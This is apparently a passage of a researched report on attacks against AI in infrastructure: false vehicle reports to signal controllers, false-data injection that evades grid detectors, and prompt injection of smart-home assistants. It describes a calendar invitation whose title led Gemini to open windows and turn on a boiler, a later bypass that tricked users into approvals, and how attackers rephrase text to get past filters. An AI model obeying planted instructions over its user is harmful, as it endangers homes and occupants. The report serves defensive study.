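At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping distance of 7 metres, the gap is 29.5 metres. A driver with nobody close ahead should be travelling at about the speed limit, so a car that reports being stationary on an empty road is suspicious. The detector then recalculates the signal plan, leaving out each of the five most suspicious vehicles in turn. If removing a vehicle would greatly reduce the total delay, the detector flags it as a likely attacker.

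In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7%. When every vehicle was connected, it caught all of them with no false alarms. When only a quarter were connected, it caught 95.4% with a 7% false-alarm rate, but 69.6% when false alarms were limited to 1%. These rates apply to each signal-planning decision. A simulation of just over an hour had roughly 70 to 140 decisions, so a 7% rate would mean about five to ten false alarms, too many for an operator to investigate each one. The attackers also did not try to avoid this detector.

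Cameras would be most useful against the smaller Cologne attack. If a queued car takes up about 7 metres, ten imaginary cars would fill 70 metres of road, which a camera could show to be empty. Twenty would fill 140 metres, part of it outside the camera's view. Comparing two sensors is also less reliable if an attacker can deceive both, as in *Cross-Modal Phantom (2026)*, which combines false camera and lidar signals against self-driving cars.

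Once a detector has raised an alarm, a system can try **repairing the readings**. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, trained a model to reconstruct the likely traffic from corrupted data before the controller uses it. In one simulated network based on Jinan, China, an attacker who could query the controller raised the average travel time to 495 seconds, and repair reduced it to 287. Results varied, and in a few cases repair made travel times slightly worse than no defence. The researchers also ran the sensors and a commercial signal controller at a real junction for about nine hours. They estimated that the whole process, including repair, would take 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, which is fast enough, but they didn't test it there against a live attack.

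Fixed timing doesn't use vehicle reports, so false ones can't affect it. Whether it is a good fallback depends on the junction. In the Jinan network, the average travel time was 428 seconds with fixed timing and 495 seconds with the learned controller under attack. At the Cologne junction, the average wait was 38.9 seconds with fixed timing but 28.4 seconds under the worst realistic attack. Switching to fixed timing there would have delayed traffic more than the attack did, and an attacker who knew this could set off the alarm on purpose to force the switch. A better-tuned fixed plan might narrow the gap. Where loop detectors still work, a city could instead fall back to actuated control, which doesn't need vehicle reports either.

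The cheapest sensible plan for a signal system is therefore to start by requiring signatures, limiting how many vehicle identities one device can use, and keeping the loop detectors in service as a check. Retraining the controller can come later. For cameras, cities should first secure the roadside computer and video link, but replacing an old detection model is also worthwhile.

### A field test

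*Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) reports that Georgia's transport department and Georgia Tech have been studying the security of the state's networked road equipment since December 2025. The researchers use a digital twin to look for abnormal behaviour in industrial controllers, such as those that move the gates on reversible lanes. To find out whether knowing the model helps an attacker, an agency would need to let people attack a signal controller under controlled conditions.

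Testing could start at several junctions with different layouts, using a copy of the controller that receives live vehicle reports but doesn't control the lights. Testers would add false reports and count how often the copy's decisions changed. This would be safe, but it couldn't measure delay, because real traffic wouldn't respond to the copy's decisions. To measure delay, the agency would need a closed road with a real signal cabinet and hired drivers in connected cars.

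Three teams would attack with the same number of valid credentials. One would know nothing about the controller, another could watch the lights and train a model to imitate it, and the third would have its parameters. Each team would attack first with the cross-checks and plausibility tests off, then with them on and the team fully informed of how they work. The agency would record the delay on every approach and the false alarms on days without an attack.

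The runs with the defences on are the most important. At Cologne, knowing the model didn't help the attacker, partly because nothing stopped them from reporting the longest possible queue. Once a city rejects crude reports, an attacker has to find false reports that pass the checks and still change the lights, and a copy of the model might help with that. If the team with the parameters then caused much more delay than the team with no knowledge of the model, cities would have good reason to hide and harden their controllers as well. If the teams still did about equally well, cities should spend the money on the reporting channel.

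## Can false grid measurements be detected?

Grid operators can check for false reports, which the signal controller in Cologne could not do. They usually collect more readings than they need to work out the grid's condition, so software can compare the readings with one another. This works well when one meter is faulty. An attacker who falsifies several readings together can defeat this check, and a digital twin that starts from those readings may then approve a dangerous command. Newer detectors catch many such attacks in simulation, but they perform much worse when the attacker can study them.

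### State estimation and the residual test

State estimation starts from a model of what each meter should read. If *z* is the list of readings, *x* the unknown state of the grid and *e* the meters' errors, then

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The matrix *H* has one row for each meter, and its values depend on the lines' connections and electrical properties. In a simplified model of a transmission grid, *x* contains the voltage angle at each bus, or connection point. This angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference point, and differences in angle between buses drive power along the lines.

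The software then finds the state that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. This least-squares estimate is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

where *W* contains the weights. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. The standard bad-data test squares each meter's residual, divides it by the variance of that meter's error and adds up the results. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. When the errors are random and follow a bell curve, the total has a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, for *m* readings and *n* unknowns. The operator can therefore choose a threshold that gives, say, 5% false alarms.

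Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each carries *x* megawatts (MW). Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total, so *H* is the column vector (1, 1, 2). If the readings are 10, 10 and 20, the estimate is (10 + 10 + 2 × 20)/6 = 10 and the residual is zero.

An attacker now changes the last reading to 24. The estimate rises to 11.33, and all three residuals are about 1.33 in size. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, the test total is 21.3, above the threshold of 5.99 that gives a 5% false alarm rate. But if the attacker changes the readings to 12, 12 and 24, the estimate is 12 and all three residuals are zero. The test raises no alarm, and the operator believes the lines are carrying 20% more power than they are.

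Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that this works on any grid. The attacker picks an error *c* to add to the estimated state and falsifies the readings by *a* = *Hc*. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before the attack. In the example, *c* is 2 and *a* is (2, 2, 4). A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it would raise more false alarms without making this attack any more visible.

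The test also needs spare readings. With only as many independent readings as unknowns, the estimate fits any readings perfectly, so the residual is always zero. Researchers mostly use model transmission grids with plenty of meters. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a 14-bus grid with 72 readings for 27 unknowns. A neighbourhood feeder, where meters don't cover every point, may have few spare readings or none.

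### What the attacker has to know and control

To carry out the 2009 attack, an attacker must know *H*, which means knowing how the grid is connected and the properties of its lines. The attacker must also control every reading that *Hc* changes, though these can be a small share of the readings in a large grid. To shift the estimated angle at one bus, for example, the attacker must falsify the readings for flows on the lines that meet there and for power entering or leaving the grid at that bus and its neighbours.

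Partial knowledge of the grid can make an attacker easier to catch. Hoque and colleagues varied how much of the falsification was consistent with the grid's physics, and the partly consistent versions were the easiest to detect. These versions changed the readings a lot but left large residuals.

Operators' software also uses the full alternating-current equations, which replace *Hx* with a nonlinear function *h*(*x*). Measurements falsified using the simplified model usually leave a residual in this software. In Hoque and colleagues' tests, the alarms stopped only as the attacker's knowledge of the grid's layout approached 50–100%.

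An attacker with full knowledge can also use the nonlinear equations, by choosing a false state *x*ₐ and adding *h*(*x*ₐ) − *h*(*x*) to the readings. Hoque and colleagues shifted one estimated angle by 4° this way. The test total averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack, and no alarm sounded. On a line with a reactance of 0.1 per unit (on a 100 megavolt-ampere base), a 4° error in the angle at one end changes the calculated flow by about 70 MW.

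Later attacks have required less knowledge of the grid. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, tested three that need no model of the grid. They use neural networks trained on past readings to produce a complete set of plausible new ones. The standard test caught at most 5% of the false readings, about the same as its false-alarm rate. However, the attacker has to replace the data on its way to the control centre, which requires more control over the data than earlier attacks did.

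### Why researchers turned to learned detectors

The residual test checks only whether the readings agree with one another. A learned detector can also check whether they look like normal operation. For example, falsified readings that imply a residential district is using its evening peak load at 3 a.m. may be consistent with one another but still suspicious.

Learned detectors do well on the attacks they have seen in training. Liu and colleagues trained three types of detector on the 2009 attack, and all had F1 scores of at least 0.96 on it. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The detectors scored between 0.00 and 0.69 on the neural-network attacks, which they had not seen. One of the three scored 0.00 against every new attack on both test grids.

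An attacker can also search for false readings that a particular detector accepts. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise falsified readings on the 14-bus grid. Over eight rounds, their attack program tried different values of *c*, used the detector to score how suspicious each one looked, and carried the least suspicious into the next round. Every attempt had the form *Hc*, so it would also have passed the residual test on the simplified model.

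The search cut the detector's F1 score from 0.97 to 0.33. In a version that was harder for the detector, some lines had no meters, and the attacker had to keep a meaningful error in the estimate. The detector caught only 26% of these attacks. Adversarial training raised this to 53%, but lowered the score on ordinary test data from 0.89 to 0.84.

The attacker in this test could see the detector's score after every attempt, which would be difficult from outside a control room. Keeping the scores private would slow the attacker down, but an attacker with enough past data might train a substitute detector and practise on that.

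In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) try to make this practice useless by randomly changing the detector's input. Before a neural network examines the readings, a program pads them with extra values that resemble the less important ones, drawing new values each time. In their tests, the attacker knows the network and its training data but not the padding.

On four test grids with 14 to 300 buses, the unprotected network detected 30–40% of the attacks. Adversarial training raised this to 59–64%, and random padding raised it to 92–96%. But padding with zeros raised it to 93–95%, so the randomness made little difference. Much of the gain may come from the attacker not knowing about the padding. An attacker who did know could generate many random paddings and look for a falsification that passes with most of them.

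Riya and colleagues also explain the improvement mathematically, but their explanation doesn't work as stated. They treat the padding as extra columns in *H*. Extra columns add to the set of falsifications that leave no residual, so any attack that passed before would still pass.

### Scores that depend on how the data are split

Some detectors seem more accurate than they are because the test data are almost the same as the training data. Grid readings change little from one moment to the next, so if researchers shuffle them before splitting them into training and test sets, many test examples will have a near-copy in the training set.

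Hoque and colleagues measured this effect with a public dataset of electrical measurements and network traffic, which they divided into 1,529 half-second windows. The detector had to tell normal operation from five types of attack. With shuffled data it scored 0.96. Keeping neighbouring windows together lowered the score to 0.93. When trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the detector averaged 0.88 over eight splits and scored 0.80 in a single test on the last quarter of the data.

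They repeated the comparison with four other types of model, and all four scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower when tested in time order than on shuffled data. A neural network given five consecutive windows had the highest score on shuffled data, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87. In the time-ordered tests, all five models except the simplest scored within 0.03 of one another. The way the researchers split the data therefore affected the score more than their choice between these models.

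Even 0.88 is probably too high. The dataset has a separate recording session for each type of attack, so a detector could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. Testing in time order doesn't fix this, because each session contributes to both the training and test sets. The false measurements were also crude. They raised the variation in current to about 11 standard deviations above normal, and in one test the detector caught all of them.

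Network traffic monitoring can miss false measurements if it checks only message headers. On recorded traffic from a real control protocol, Hoque and colleagues' detector caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. It caught only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because it checked the headers and not the values inside the messages. It also gave false alarms in 2.4% of two-minute windows, or about six in an eight-hour shift.

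### Readings that are too consistent

One weakness of the neural-network attacks that Liu and colleagues studied is that their false readings tend to be too consistent with one another. Real meter readings contain small random errors that a network can't predict from its input, so a network trained to reproduce past readings as closely as possible tends to smooth these errors out.

In the example with two lines, real readings might be 10.3, 9.8 and 20.1. The estimate is then 10.05, with residuals of 0.25, −0.25 and 0. A network might replace the readings with 12.0, 12.0 and 24.0, which leave no residual. One such set could occur by chance, but this would be extremely unlikely on a grid with dozens of spare readings.

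The standard test misses this because it raises an alarm only when the total is too high. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold, set using only normal data. The two-sided test caught 89–99% of the attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of normal readings. The typical total under attack was 4 to 44 times smaller than normal. Given the same residuals, three standard outlier detectors, which look for unusually distant values, caught at most 6% of the attacks.

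The lower threshold doesn't help detect the 2009 attack, which adds *Hc* to the genuine readings and leaves their measurement errors unchanged. For example, adding (2, 2, 4) to the real readings above gives 12.3, 11.8 and 24.1, with the same residuals as before. An attacker using a neural network could also add random errors of a realistic size. Liu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt in this way.

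The test is also less reliable when the meters' errors don't follow a bell curve. In further simulations with other kinds of error, it caught 70–88% of attacks. It caught the fewest when the errors were correlated, meaning that several meters were wrong in the same direction. A trained classifier still caught about 99%, but a utility would need labelled examples of the attack to train it.

### Small and slow falsifications

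An attacker can also keep false readings within ordinary meter error. On some grids, certain combinations of voltage angles barely affect the readings. If a change of 1 in the state changes a reading by only 0.01, an attacker who falsifies that reading by 0.01 moves the estimate by 1.

In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build an attack that moved the estimated states by more than 5% while the residual stayed near 0.00005, too small to trigger the standard test. They assumed a strong attacker who had plenty of past data and, in most tests, could alter every measuring device.

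Li and colleagues' detector learns the physical relationships between readings from recent data. In a triangle of three lines, for example, the flows might always satisfy *P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0, as flows of 3, 5 and 2 do. Many learned detectors first rescale each sensor's readings separately, which can break such a relationship. Dividing these three flows by 3, 5 and 2 turns them all into 1, and 1 − 1 + 1 is not 0. Their detector instead rescales all the readings from one moment by the same factor, which keeps the sum at zero. It then measures how far new readings depart from the learned relationships.

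On the 14-bus grid, two advanced neural-network detectors did about as well as Li and colleagues' detector. On larger grids, with up to 118 buses, those two had trouble locating the attack and gave false alarms after it ended. Li and colleagues' detector still separated the attack from normal operation, as long as the meters' errors had a standard deviation of no more than about 0.01 per unit (1% of the base value). With larger errors, none of the methods could reliably tell the attack from normal variation.

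The analysis also suggests a way to evade the detector. An attacker who estimates *H* from noisy records makes small mistakes, which leave a trace. This trace shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records would halve it. An attacker with the utility's own grid model could avoid these mistakes altogether.

Slow attacks can evade detectors that look for sudden changes. Hoque and colleagues raised the false angle a little at each step and compared two detectors. One predicted the next estimate from the recent trend and checked whether the actual estimate differed sharply from it. The other learned which combinations of voltages normally occur as demand rises and falls, and measured how far the estimate was from the nearest one. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught in 50 trials.

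| Added error per step | Trend, 14 buses | Normal combinations, 14 buses | Trend, 118 buses | Normal combinations, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend detector adapts to a slow attack and treats it as normal. The other detector responds to the total error, however gradually it builds up. On the small grid, it could detect an error of about 0.36°, or roughly 6 MW on the line described earlier. It did worse on the large grid, where Hoque and colleagues had expected it to catch nearly every attack. They suspect that the slowest attacks ended before the error was large enough to detect, but they have not yet measured the detection limit for that grid.

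An attacker who knew about this detector could alter measurements at several buses together to imitate a normal change in demand. Hoque and colleagues calculated that this is difficult if the attacker wants to shift one particular angle, because on average 88% of such a change falls outside the normal combinations. They didn't test this kind of coordinated attack.

### Which attackers knew the detector

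The results above are hard to rank because the attackers had such different knowledge.

| Detector | Attacks caught | What the attacker knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Hoque and colleagues) | 26%, or 53% after adversarial training | Could query it and see its score |
| Normal combinations of voltages (Hoque and colleagues) | 48–100% for the slowest attack | Did not adapt to it |
| Lower and upper residual thresholds (Liu and colleagues) | 89–99% | Did not adapt to it |
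| Random padding (Riya and colleagues) | 92–96% | Knew the network, but not the padding |
| Learned physical relationships (Li and colleagues) | Clear signal up to about 1% meter error | Knew how the readings normally vary, but did not target the detector |

The detector with by far the lowest score is the only one whose attacker could test falsified measurements on it directly. It isn't necessarily the worst design, since the others might do just as badly under the same conditions. A utility should treat the high percentages as results against attackers who haven't studied its defences. Protection against those attackers is still useful, because most of the recent attacks on city services were much simpler.

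### Unfamiliar grids

Good results on several grids don't show that a detector would work on a new one. Liu and colleagues set thresholds separately for each grid, and Hoque and colleagues fitted the voltage detector to each one. A city that bought such a detector would have to refit it on its own data, which might already contain errors or an attack.

The relationships between measurements can also change when the grid does. In Li and colleagues' triangle of lines, opening a switch on one line removes the relationship between the three flows. Halving the reactance of another line changes the relationship to 0.5*P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0. A detector that still expected the old relationship could mistake routine switching for an attack. Li and colleagues propose updating the detector after small changes to the grid and refitting it after large ones. These updates would need protection too,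 because an attacker who falsified readings during an update might train the detector to accept them.

### When explanations help the attacker

Operators are more likely to trust an alarm if they can see what caused it. CISA advises operators to ask for explanations, and one way to provide them is with explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines how attackers could use these tools. Its experiments cover models that detect intrusions or classify power disturbances, so the results apply only indirectly to detectors of false measurements.

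In one experiment, Sánchez Collado targeted models that detect attacks in network traffic. An explanation tool identified the two most influential inputs, a device address and a message length. Changing these cut a random forest's detection of denial-of-service traffic from 94.8% to 1%. When the same change was applied to every pair of inputs, changing this pair harmed detection most. For attacks that altered data, however, the changes raised the random forest's detection rate from 88.9% to 100%.

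Explanations also made data poisoning more effective against one model, which monitored the digital current and voltage readings that devices in a substation send each other. With clean training data, the model mistook 81 attacks for normal traffic. Corrupting eight randomly chosen inputs raised this to 97, and corrupting the eight that an explanation tool ranked highest raised it to 194. Overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, so an operator might not notice. The same approach had no such effect on a model for another substation protocol.

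A third result is less certain. When a model that classifies power disturbances was trained on poisoned data, the number of disturbances it labelled as normal rose from 26 to 276 on average, with a standard deviation of 372. Corrupting a larger set of inputs at random caused about 1,063 such errors, but also cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 69%, which an operator would surely notice. The explanations mainly made the attack harder to spot.

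In the network-traffic experiment, the attacker already had full knowledge of the model and could have produced the explanations without the operator's help. The experiment therefore shows that explanations help an attacker, but not how much an attacker would gain from seeing the operator's screen. An attacker who can't get a copy of the model would probably gain the most. Sánchez Collado expects the EU AI Act's transparency rules to give explanations to more people, including outside auditors and companies that integrate the systems.

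Explanations also help defenders find faults in detectors. Hoque and colleagues used an explanation tool on their own detector and found that it relied most on the number and total size of network messages. Both could reflect the recording session as easily as the attack, so the researchers became more cautious about the detector's scores. Without the explanation, a utility might have bought a detector that had learned patterns unrelated to the attack.

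The official advice is therefore still sound, as long as operators treat explanations as sensitive. Developers need full detail when they test a detector. Control-room staff need to know which substation or meter looks wrong, but rarely need exact scores for every input. Utilities should keep those scores on the control network and give outside auditors supervised access.

Changing what a detector relies on may offer less protection. Sánchez Collado randomised the device addresses in network traffic so that a random forest detector couldn't depend on them. Its accuracy on ordinary traffic fell only from 99% to 95%, but deliberately designed attacks still reduced it to 13%.

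### A test outside simulation

A convincing test would use at least a year of readings from a working grid, including storms, failed meters and routine switching. Developers would fit the detector to the first months and test it on the later ones. They would then install the detector at a second utility, using only the data and time that an ordinary customer would have. Real readings are especially important for Liu and colleagues' method, which depends on the pattern of the meters' errors.

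As with the traffic signals, testers can work on a copy, here a second state estimator that receives the utility's readings but controls nothing. This would show whether the detector catches false measurements, but not how operators would respond. Testers could study attacks on the devices themselves in a test substation with real meters and communications equipment. Hoque and colleagues used real network traffic in some experiments and a realistic grid model in others, and they name combining the two as the next step.

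The testers should have the detector's code, thresholds and explanations, and the utility's model of the grid. They would control a fixed number of meters, first in one substation and then in several, and could make their changes over days or weeks. Testers with less information could repeat the attacks to show how much secrecy helps.

The main result should be the largest error, in volts or megawatts, that the testers can keep in the estimate without triggering an alarm. The percentage of attacks caught is a poor substitute because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose. The utility should also set how many false alarms it can accept each week. If the estimator runs every five minutes, a 4% false alarm rate means about 12 false alarms a day.

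Other researchers should be able to repeat the test. Sánchez Collado reviewed 34 papers on attacks against AI in power grids and found that only six had published their code, and only one of those programs ran without changes.

The utility can then compare the largest error attackers can hide with its safety margins. If they can hide a 2 MW error on a line that operators always keep 10 MW below its limit, the detector is good enough for that line. If they can hide a 20 MW error, the utility needs evidence they can't falsify, such as readings from independent meters or results from active tests of the grid.

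## Can AI in homes and buildings resist planted instructions and readings?

In some homes, language-model assistants control lights, boilers and windows, and they routinely read text from outside, such as calendar invitations. Researchers have planted instructions in such text, and the assistants followed them. A grid operator can check a suspicious reading against the physics of the network, but no equation can determine whether a sentence in an invitation is a command from the assistant's user. Newer models and filters have made this attack harder, but the most reliable protection is to limit what an assistant can do after it has read outside text. The learned controllers that run heating and cooling in larger buildings read numbers instead of text, so an attacker has to falsify a temperature or a headcount.

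### From a sentence to a switch

The language model in a smart home controls devices only through a program. The program sends it the user's request and a list of the home's devices, their current settings and the commands each one accepts. The model replies with a command in a fixed format, which the program passes to the home-automation system. In an example from *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), the list shows a bedroom light at brightness 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Because such a limit is only text in the prompt, it can't stop a hijacked model from requesting a value outside it. If the model requests a boiler temperature above the permitted range, the program has to reject the command.

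The interface between the model and the home also determines how much a hijacked model could do. Home Assistant, a popular open-source system, gives language models an interface that covers only the devices the owner has exposed and excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, chose a broader interface because they wanted agents to also handle problems such as failed automations. An attacker who hijacked such an agent would gain the same access.

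In Google's Gemini assistant, a central model plans how to meet the user's request and calls specialised agents, such as one that reads the calendar and one that operates lights, thermostats and locks through Google Home.

All these assistants can mistake text they read for commands. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains why. Software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved text into one long sequence before the model processes it. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes every part in the same way, and its training makes it likely to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can train it to favour the user's instructions, but this doesn't guarantee that it will ignore others.

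### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used this weakness to operate devices in a real apartment through Gemini. They sent a test user a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the title to the central model along with the genuine events. Google had barred agents from calling one another, so a hijacked calendar agent couldn't open a window directly. But the central model, which had now received the planted text, could call any agent. After the user's next ordinary reply, Gemini turned on the boiler, switched on the lights or opened the windows.

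An attacker needed only the user's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The study covers 14 attack scenarios, most of them digital, such as stealing emails or starting a video call. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats have a high to critical risk rating, although the ratings they list come to ten out of 14, or 71%. They rated the operational impact of the appliance attacks as minor, meaning that the user could easily reverse them, but their other ratings were often higher.

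| Effect | Operational | Financial | Privacy | Safety | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows open | Minor | Negligible | Critical | Severe | Critical |
| Boiler turns on | Minor | Minor | Negligible | Moderate | High |
| Lights turn on or off | Minor | Minor | Negligible | Moderate | High |

An open window is easy to close, but a burglar may have come in by then.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. It then introduced more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and better filters for planted instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Google also said it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, to confirm that the defences worked.

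A researcher at SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, soon found a way around them. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Gemini now refused the original technique every time, but a planted message could lead users to approve an action they didn't know about. The researcher used this method to gain control of windows, lights and a boiler again. SafeBreach reported the method in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved filter had stopped it.

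This episode casts doubt on how Nassi and colleagues estimated the risk that would remain after good defences. They scored each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as the expertise and equipment it required, and averaged the scores. The original appliance attacks averaged 2.5, which counts as very likely. They assumed that, against a full set of defences, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. This lowers the average to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes moderately likely. One extra point on any factor would raise the risk of open windows from medium to high. Google's defences differed from the proposed set, so the bypass doesn't disprove the estimate. However, the SafeBreach researcher found the bypass by trial and error and didn't describe using a processor cluster.

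### Television, conversation and a real fall

An assistant with cameras and microphones can also mistake ordinary sights and sounds for commands. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 19 scenes in a home to test this. Few involve an attacker. In most, the assistant has to recognise that speech on television, words on a screen or a conversation between two people isn't a request. Others test whether it can tell a yoga pose from a fall.

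The researchers scored 17 of the scenes. In 14 of them, the right response was to do nothing or at most ask the user, and in the other three it was to act. The researchers compared conventional detectors, which react to a wake word, a body position or text on a screen, with several arrangements of AI models.

| System | Acted when it shouldn't have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
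| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model, given only the video | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 |
| Model that hears and sees, with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 |
| Three AI agents with different roles | 0 | 0 |
| One AI model deciding between two others | 1 | 1 |

A single detection rate would hide this pattern, because a system that always refused would be right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82%. The three agents with different roles did always refuse. The detectors' results are also somewhat artificial, since Zhang and colleagues didn't run any detectors. They wrote down how a rule-based system would respond to each scene and assumed it would never fail to detect its cue.

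None of the nine AI configurations raised the alarm for the real fall. The model that took both audio and visual input usually chose to ask the user, but an unconscious person could not answer. Its decisions also changed between repeated runs in 16 of the 17 scenes.

The researchers calculate that a system that always chose correctly between the detectors and the vision model would be right in 16 scenes (94.1%), but nobody has built one. They suggest letting a physical sensor detect falls and using an AI model to filter out false alarms. But in their test, the vision model blocked the alarm for the real fall, so it would have cancelled the sensor's alarm too. A safer version would let the AI model add information to an alarm but not cancel it.

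People can also plant instructions in sound on purpose. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), speech played while the user was speaking led a test agent to switch off a burglar alarm.

### Which defences survive an attacker who adapts

Some models resist planted instructions much better than others. Hofer and colleagues used one language model to write and refine attacks on another. These attacks succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model and about 5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5. But when the researchers made four separate attempts at each of the 80 test cases, at least one attempt succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of them. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that more capable models aren't necessarily more robust. Models also rarely refused a planted instruction openly, so a user might get no warning of the attack. Even a 5% success rate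 matters when an attacker can send the same message to thousands of homes, for example to switch many appliances at once.

Developers can add defences around the model. They can filter the text it reads, separate the user's commands from everything else, limit which tools it may call, or ask the user to confirm. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences of the first three kinds in *AutoDojo*. Their attack program uses a language model to improve each planted text over six rounds, with only the text's success or failure as feedback. The table combines their results for a GPT-4o-mini agent with SafeBreach's experience. It gives the drop in ordinary tasks completed in percentage points, except for the filters, where it gives the share of completed tasks lost.

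| Defence | Success of an attacker who adapts | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | None |
| Input filter (PIGuard) | 28.0%, compared with 0% for a fixed attack | A quarter to a half |
| Input filter (ProtectAI) | 15.4%, compared with 7.2% | A quarter to a half |
| Limits on tools (Progent) | 7.7% | Up to 7 points |
| Limits on tools, with an AI judge (DRIFT) | 6.4%, compared with 2.6% | 18 points |
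| Tracking where text came from (ROPE) | At most 11% in any group of tasks | Up to 7 points |
| User confirmation and filters (Gemini) | Bypassed by SafeBreach, then fixed | Interruptions |

**Filters** look for text that reads like an instruction, so an attacker can get past them by rephrasing an instruction as ordinary information. They also remove harmless text that the agent needs, which is why they make it so much worse at ordinary tasks. Google's fix for the second Gemini attack was a better filter, so an attacker may well find another wording that passes.

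**Separating commands from other text** was one of the weaker defences in Ma and colleagues' tests when the developer only marked the untrusted parts and relied on the model to respect the marks. ROPE and CaMeL are stronger because they use software outside the model to track where information comes from, though both depend on someone writing the right rules. ROPE allows a sensitive action only if its details can be traced to the user, so a window command that came from an invitation would fail however the attacker phrased it. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also blocked more ordinary tasks than any other defence.

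**Limits on tools** apply containment to each request. If the user asks what is in the calendar, the agent gets permission only to read events. This is harder when the request is vague. Unlike "set the bedroom to 19 degrees", "do everything on my list" leaves the choice of actions to whoever wrote the list. Against PIGuard, the adapting attack succeeded in 17.3% of tasks that the user had fully specified and 54.2% of those where outside text determined the action. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at 11% or below in every group of tasks, partly because they often allowed the agent only to read during vague tasks. A home assistant with these limits would sometimes fail to do what its owner wanted.

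These tests covered office and everyday online tasks, not home devices, and the attacker knew little about the defence. Ma and colleagues cite stronger attacks by Nasr and others, who knew exactly how each defence worked and broke many published ones more than 90% of the time. Makers of home assistants should expect determined attackers, since anyone can buy the same product and practise on it.

**User confirmation** relies on people noticing that something is wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 303 people to do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and technical experts were more easily fooled in some tasks. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the user and were easy to check.

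People also tire of permission requests. In a study of 16 people who use AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read the requests carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that when a request asks users to allow "this action" without explaining it, they can only guess what it means. An owner could let the assistant dim lights without asking and require confirmation only for actions such as opening a window. The request should come from the phone's own software, not the assistant, and should name the device and the source of the instruction. A user would then see that the instruction to open the bedroom window came from a stranger's invitation.

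Asking users for confirmation less often leaves more actions without that protection. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small amounts always succeeded when there was no limit on the total, and never succeeded when there was one. A heating system that asks the user about changes of more than 2 degrees would need a similar limit on the total change per day.

### False temperatures and headcounts in commercial buildings

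A learned heating and cooling controller typically tries to use little energy while keeping people comfortable. Its training might use a reward such as

reward = −(energy used) − *λ* × (degrees outside the comfort range)

where *λ* sets how much comfort matters. The controller calculates both the situation and its own success from sensor readings, so a false reading can make a bad decision look like a good one.

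Suppose an office should be kept at 22°C while it is 32°C outside. Each degree of difference lets in 0.5 kilowatts (kW) of heat, and people and equipment add another 5 kW, so the cooling system must remove 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10 kW. If an attacker makes the thermometer read 3 degrees too high, the controller will cool the room to 19°C but report 22°C. The staff will be cold, and the cooling system will have to remove 0.5 × 13 + 5 = 11.5 kW, or 15% more heat.

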